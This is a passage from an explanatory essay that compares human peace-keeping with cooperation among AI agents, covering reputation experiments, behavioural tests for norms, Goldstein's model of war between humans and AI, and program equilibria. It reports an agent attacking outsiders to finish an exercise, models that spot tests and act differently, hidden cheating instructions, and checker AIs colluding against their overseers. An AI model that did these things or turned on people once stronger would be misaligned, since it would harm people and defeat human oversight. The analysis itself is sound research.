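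Cooperation dropped sharply when agents could post only a 1 or a 0 instead of words and had no agreed meaning for the digits. Several models did worse even with an agreed meaning. Praise and criticism can evidently help agents settle on a standard, whether or not the agents feel anything.

*CoopEval* is less encouraging about reputation. Its researchers measured average payoffs on a scale from 0, where nobody cooperates, to 100, where everyone does.

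| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Record of a partner's past moves, and of that partner's earlier partners | 23 |
| Record of a partner's past moves only | 32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 |
| Mediator | 70 |
| Contract | 80 |

Agents with access to records cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. *CoopEval* cites an earlier study suggesting that people tend to do the opposite and give more when reputation is involved. Zhu and colleagues' results may differ because their agents could explain their judgments, whereas these agents saw only lists of moves. The games and models also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

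Reputation can also break down when agents disagree about the past. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis in which rules that had sustained cooperation became unstable once each agent kept its own incomplete and sometimes mistaken record. Software can supply a common record more reliably than village gossip can. But if every agent reads the same false accusation, all of them could turn on the accused at once. In Vanzolini's account, the Aweti avoid this danger by never agreeing on who is guilty.

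### A future together

People who expect to meet again have a reason to keep the peace, although Glowacki's cases show that they often fail to. In Zhu and colleagues' game, an agent that gives in one round can receive in the next. As in the raiding game, this exchange works only if agents value the future enough. If the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, agents must value the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one.

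Agents lose this reason to give when they know which round is last. Nobody gains by giving in the last round, so giving in the round before it can't affect what anyone receives later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. When the agents knew how long the game would last, the reasoning models mostly refused to give, even with public messages. Some chat models still gave.

Many AI agents work under similar conditions, because an operator starts them for one task and then shuts them down. A developer can give an agent a longer future by linking it to its owner's lasting account, as proposals for identifiers would do. But the owner would face the later losses, so for this to encourage cooperation, the agent would have to give weight to them. Current agents don't always respond to the future as theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues found that cooperation generally rose as agents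 gave the future more weight, but in *CoopEval*, cooperation between repeat partners in the prisoner's dilemma hardly changed as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 percent.

| Condition | Link to peace among people | Present AI agents | What engineering can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for others' goods | mixed | have it for some tasks | supply it by dividing access |
| Risk of injury and death | weak for attackers | lack it | imitate it, perhaps dangerously |
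| Kinship and marriage | equivocal | lack it | imitate the cost of attacking relatives |
| Upbringing | unclear | have training instead | supply dispositions that may not carry over |
| Emotion in ritual | plausible but hard to isolate | unknown | supply the public record, imitate the feeling |
| Memory and reputation | works both ways | varies with the system | supply shared records |
| A future together | strong in theory, uneven in practice | often lack it | supply it through the owner |

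### Whether AI norms need human psychology

Anagnou and Salge would object to starting from human conditions at all. If researchers look for shame, shared intentions or beliefs about other minds, they will find norms among AI agents only where those norms work as human ones do. Agents might keep one another in line by some other means that nobody is looking for. They propose a definition based on behavior, with three tests:

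1. Do the agents in a group come to act more alike?
2. Does the pattern disappear when researchers remove the agents' ability to reward or punish one another? A pattern that survives still counts if the same group once enforced it.
3. Do similar groups settle on different patterns?

Animals that all drink at the only water source pass the first test but not the second, because the landscape produces the pattern. High-speed trading firms pass the second because they react to one another, but their race for speed fails the third because every market of this kind ends in one. Groups of 24 language-model agents that earned points for choosing the same name for an object passed all three. In later work, some populations failed the third test because they always settled on the same word once they were large enough.

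Anagnou and Salge think researchers who find a norm should then ask what the agents act as if they care about. Most experiments can't show this because the prompt tells agents to maximize points. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2026 study by Bito and colleagues that gave no such goal. In a simulated meeting, models heard the others argue for one side of a question with no correct answer, then voted. Five of the six models gave in more often when their standing was involved, for instance when the ballot was named instead of secret, as if they cared what colleagues thought of them.

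A psychologist who knew only about people could have predicted this result, because the models learned from human writing. Anagnou and Salge accept that models have tendencies that come from people, and object only to definitions that require human capacities. Human psychology therefore remains a good source of guesses about agents, as long as researchers test those guesses.

The third test is also a poor guide for developers. They would hope for every population of agents to learn not to attack others, but that outcome would fail the test. The second test is more useful. Researchers could remove the penalties from a peaceful group of agents and see whether attacks begin. If attacks began, the peace would depend on enforcement, and the developer would have to keep the penalties in place.

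### Goldstein on war between humans and AI

Goldstein considers AI systems that have human-level power, think strategically and have goals that conflict with people's. War would still waste resources, so both sides should prefer a deal. Suppose they compete for resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20. Each side expects 40 from fighting, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 40.

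He thinks such deals would often fail because the two sides would lack information that human enemies usually have. AI capabilities are hard to measure, there is no record of earlier wars between humans and AI, and the two sides may reason differently from the same evidence. If each side believed it had a 70 percent chance of winning, each would expect to get 56 from war, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

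A deal would also fail if one side expected the other to overtake it in power. Suppose people have a 70 percent chance of winning a war now but only a 20 percent chance in a few years. They would accept a lasting share of 60 out of 100 today, but the AI systems could later expect 64 from war and would no longer settle for 40. People who foresaw this might attack first.

Finally, Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems would lack focal points, the obvious limits that enemies can observe in a war without a detailed agreement. Human armies can spare each other's civilians or stop at a river, but AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return, and their data centers may stand inside human cities.

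One objection to the argument about information is that people can test an AI system thousands of times, which no state can do with an enemy's army. But testing helps only if the system doesn't hide what it can do, and even then a test score doesn't measure the chance of victory. Better measurement is one of Goldstein's own proposals.

The argument about focal points may demand too much symmetry. The Enga paid for a human life with pigs, so enemies can agree on an exchange between very different things. Goldstein mentions a similar idea, a published list that matches each human city to a computing center of equal value. But the two sides might not agree on such a list, just as the Wanggulam could rarely agree on a payment. AI systems that learned from human writing would also know which limits people consider obvious, though they might not respect them.

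The argument about shifting power is the hardest to answer, since AI capabilities are still growing quickly. Goldstein would cap that growth. None of the peace systems that anthropologists have studied joined parties as different as people and machines, so their success offers little reassurance about peace between people and AI agents.

### What agents lack that people would be better without

AI agents also lack some of the human reasons for war. They have no brothers to avenge, and they don't gain wives or their friends' admiration by raiding. In *CoopEval*, the agents almost never gave competitiveness as a reason for their choices. But their instructions were to maximize their own points, and their written reasoning may leave things out.

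Agents can carry on a feud without any appetite for revenge. Liu and colleagues found that agents with long records fell into cycles of retaliation, yet words of suspicion were about as frequent in their reasoning as before, while words about trust and lasting cooperation were rarer. The agents seem to have retaliated because the record was full of retaliation. Spelling out their reasoning often made this worse. In the game where reasoning reduced its cooperation most, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly but only 7 percent of the time when it reasoned first. An assigned task can also replace status as a motive, as when Mythos 5 attacked outsiders to complete an exercise.

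A clearer advantage is that developers can inspect and test agents before releasing them. They can run the same agent through one situation many times, changing a single sentence, whereas nobody could replay a Waorani raid. But the tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can pass every test and still behave differently on anything else. Tests therefore deter bad conduct only if the agent can't tell them from real use, and newer models often suspect it when they are being tested.

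### Agents that read each other's code

People can't show one another their intentions, so they rely on gestures such as breaking spears. Software agents could go further and show each other their code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to work from the 1980s. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither owner would gain by replacing only their own program.

In the raiding game, mutual peace gives each side 3, mutual raiding gives each 1, and a lone raider gets 5 while its victim gets 0. Suppose both owners submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, keep the peace. Otherwise, raid." The programs match, so each owner gets 3. If one owner submits anything else, the other program raids, and the owner who switched gets at most 1. Peace therefore holds even though the programs meet only once and no court enforces it. A developer who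 doesn't want an agent to threaten attacks could have it refuse to trade instead, provided that the other side would lose more from the lost trade than it would gain by cheating.

A program that requires an exact match is fragile, because one extra space in the other's code would start a war. A more flexible program keeps the peace if it can prove that the other will do the same. When two such programs meet, this looks circular, since what each does depends on a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves the problem. Roughly, it says that if a system can prove that a proof of a statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. Here, the system can prove that a proof of mutual peace would lead both programs to keep the peace, so it can prove that they will. Duclaux and colleagues checked by computer that this result holds for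 programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough.

Another kind of program runs the other one and copies what it does. Two of these would simulate each other forever, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a version that sometimes keeps the peace without running the other program. If it does so 5 percent of the time, the chain of simulations stops after 20 programs on average, and both sides keep the peace. A program that always raids would raid it successfully 5 percent of the time and average 1.2, far less than the 3 it would get from mutual peace. With three players, each simulation can start almost two more, and the number of simulations can grow out of control.

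Reading each other's code doesn't guarantee peace, because mutual raiding is also an equilibrium. If both programs always raid, neither owner gains by changing only their own. A modern AI agent's behavior also depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet use them to prove what it will do.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore examined programs that learn only partial information about each other, such as which company made the other program. They proved that if each owner can secretly substitute a program that looks the same but acts differently, the possible stable outcomes are the same as if nobody could see any code. For example, a company might show its partner a well-behaved model but run it with hidden instructions to cheat. The partner would need evidence of what is actually running, including the instructions.

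Duclaux and colleagues found in experiments that giving programs more information about each other increased cooperation. They treat this as a warning, because developers often use one AI system to check another, and the two could cooperate against the people relying on the check. A developer might therefore let agents from rival companies inspect each other but keep an agent from inspecting the system that monitors it.
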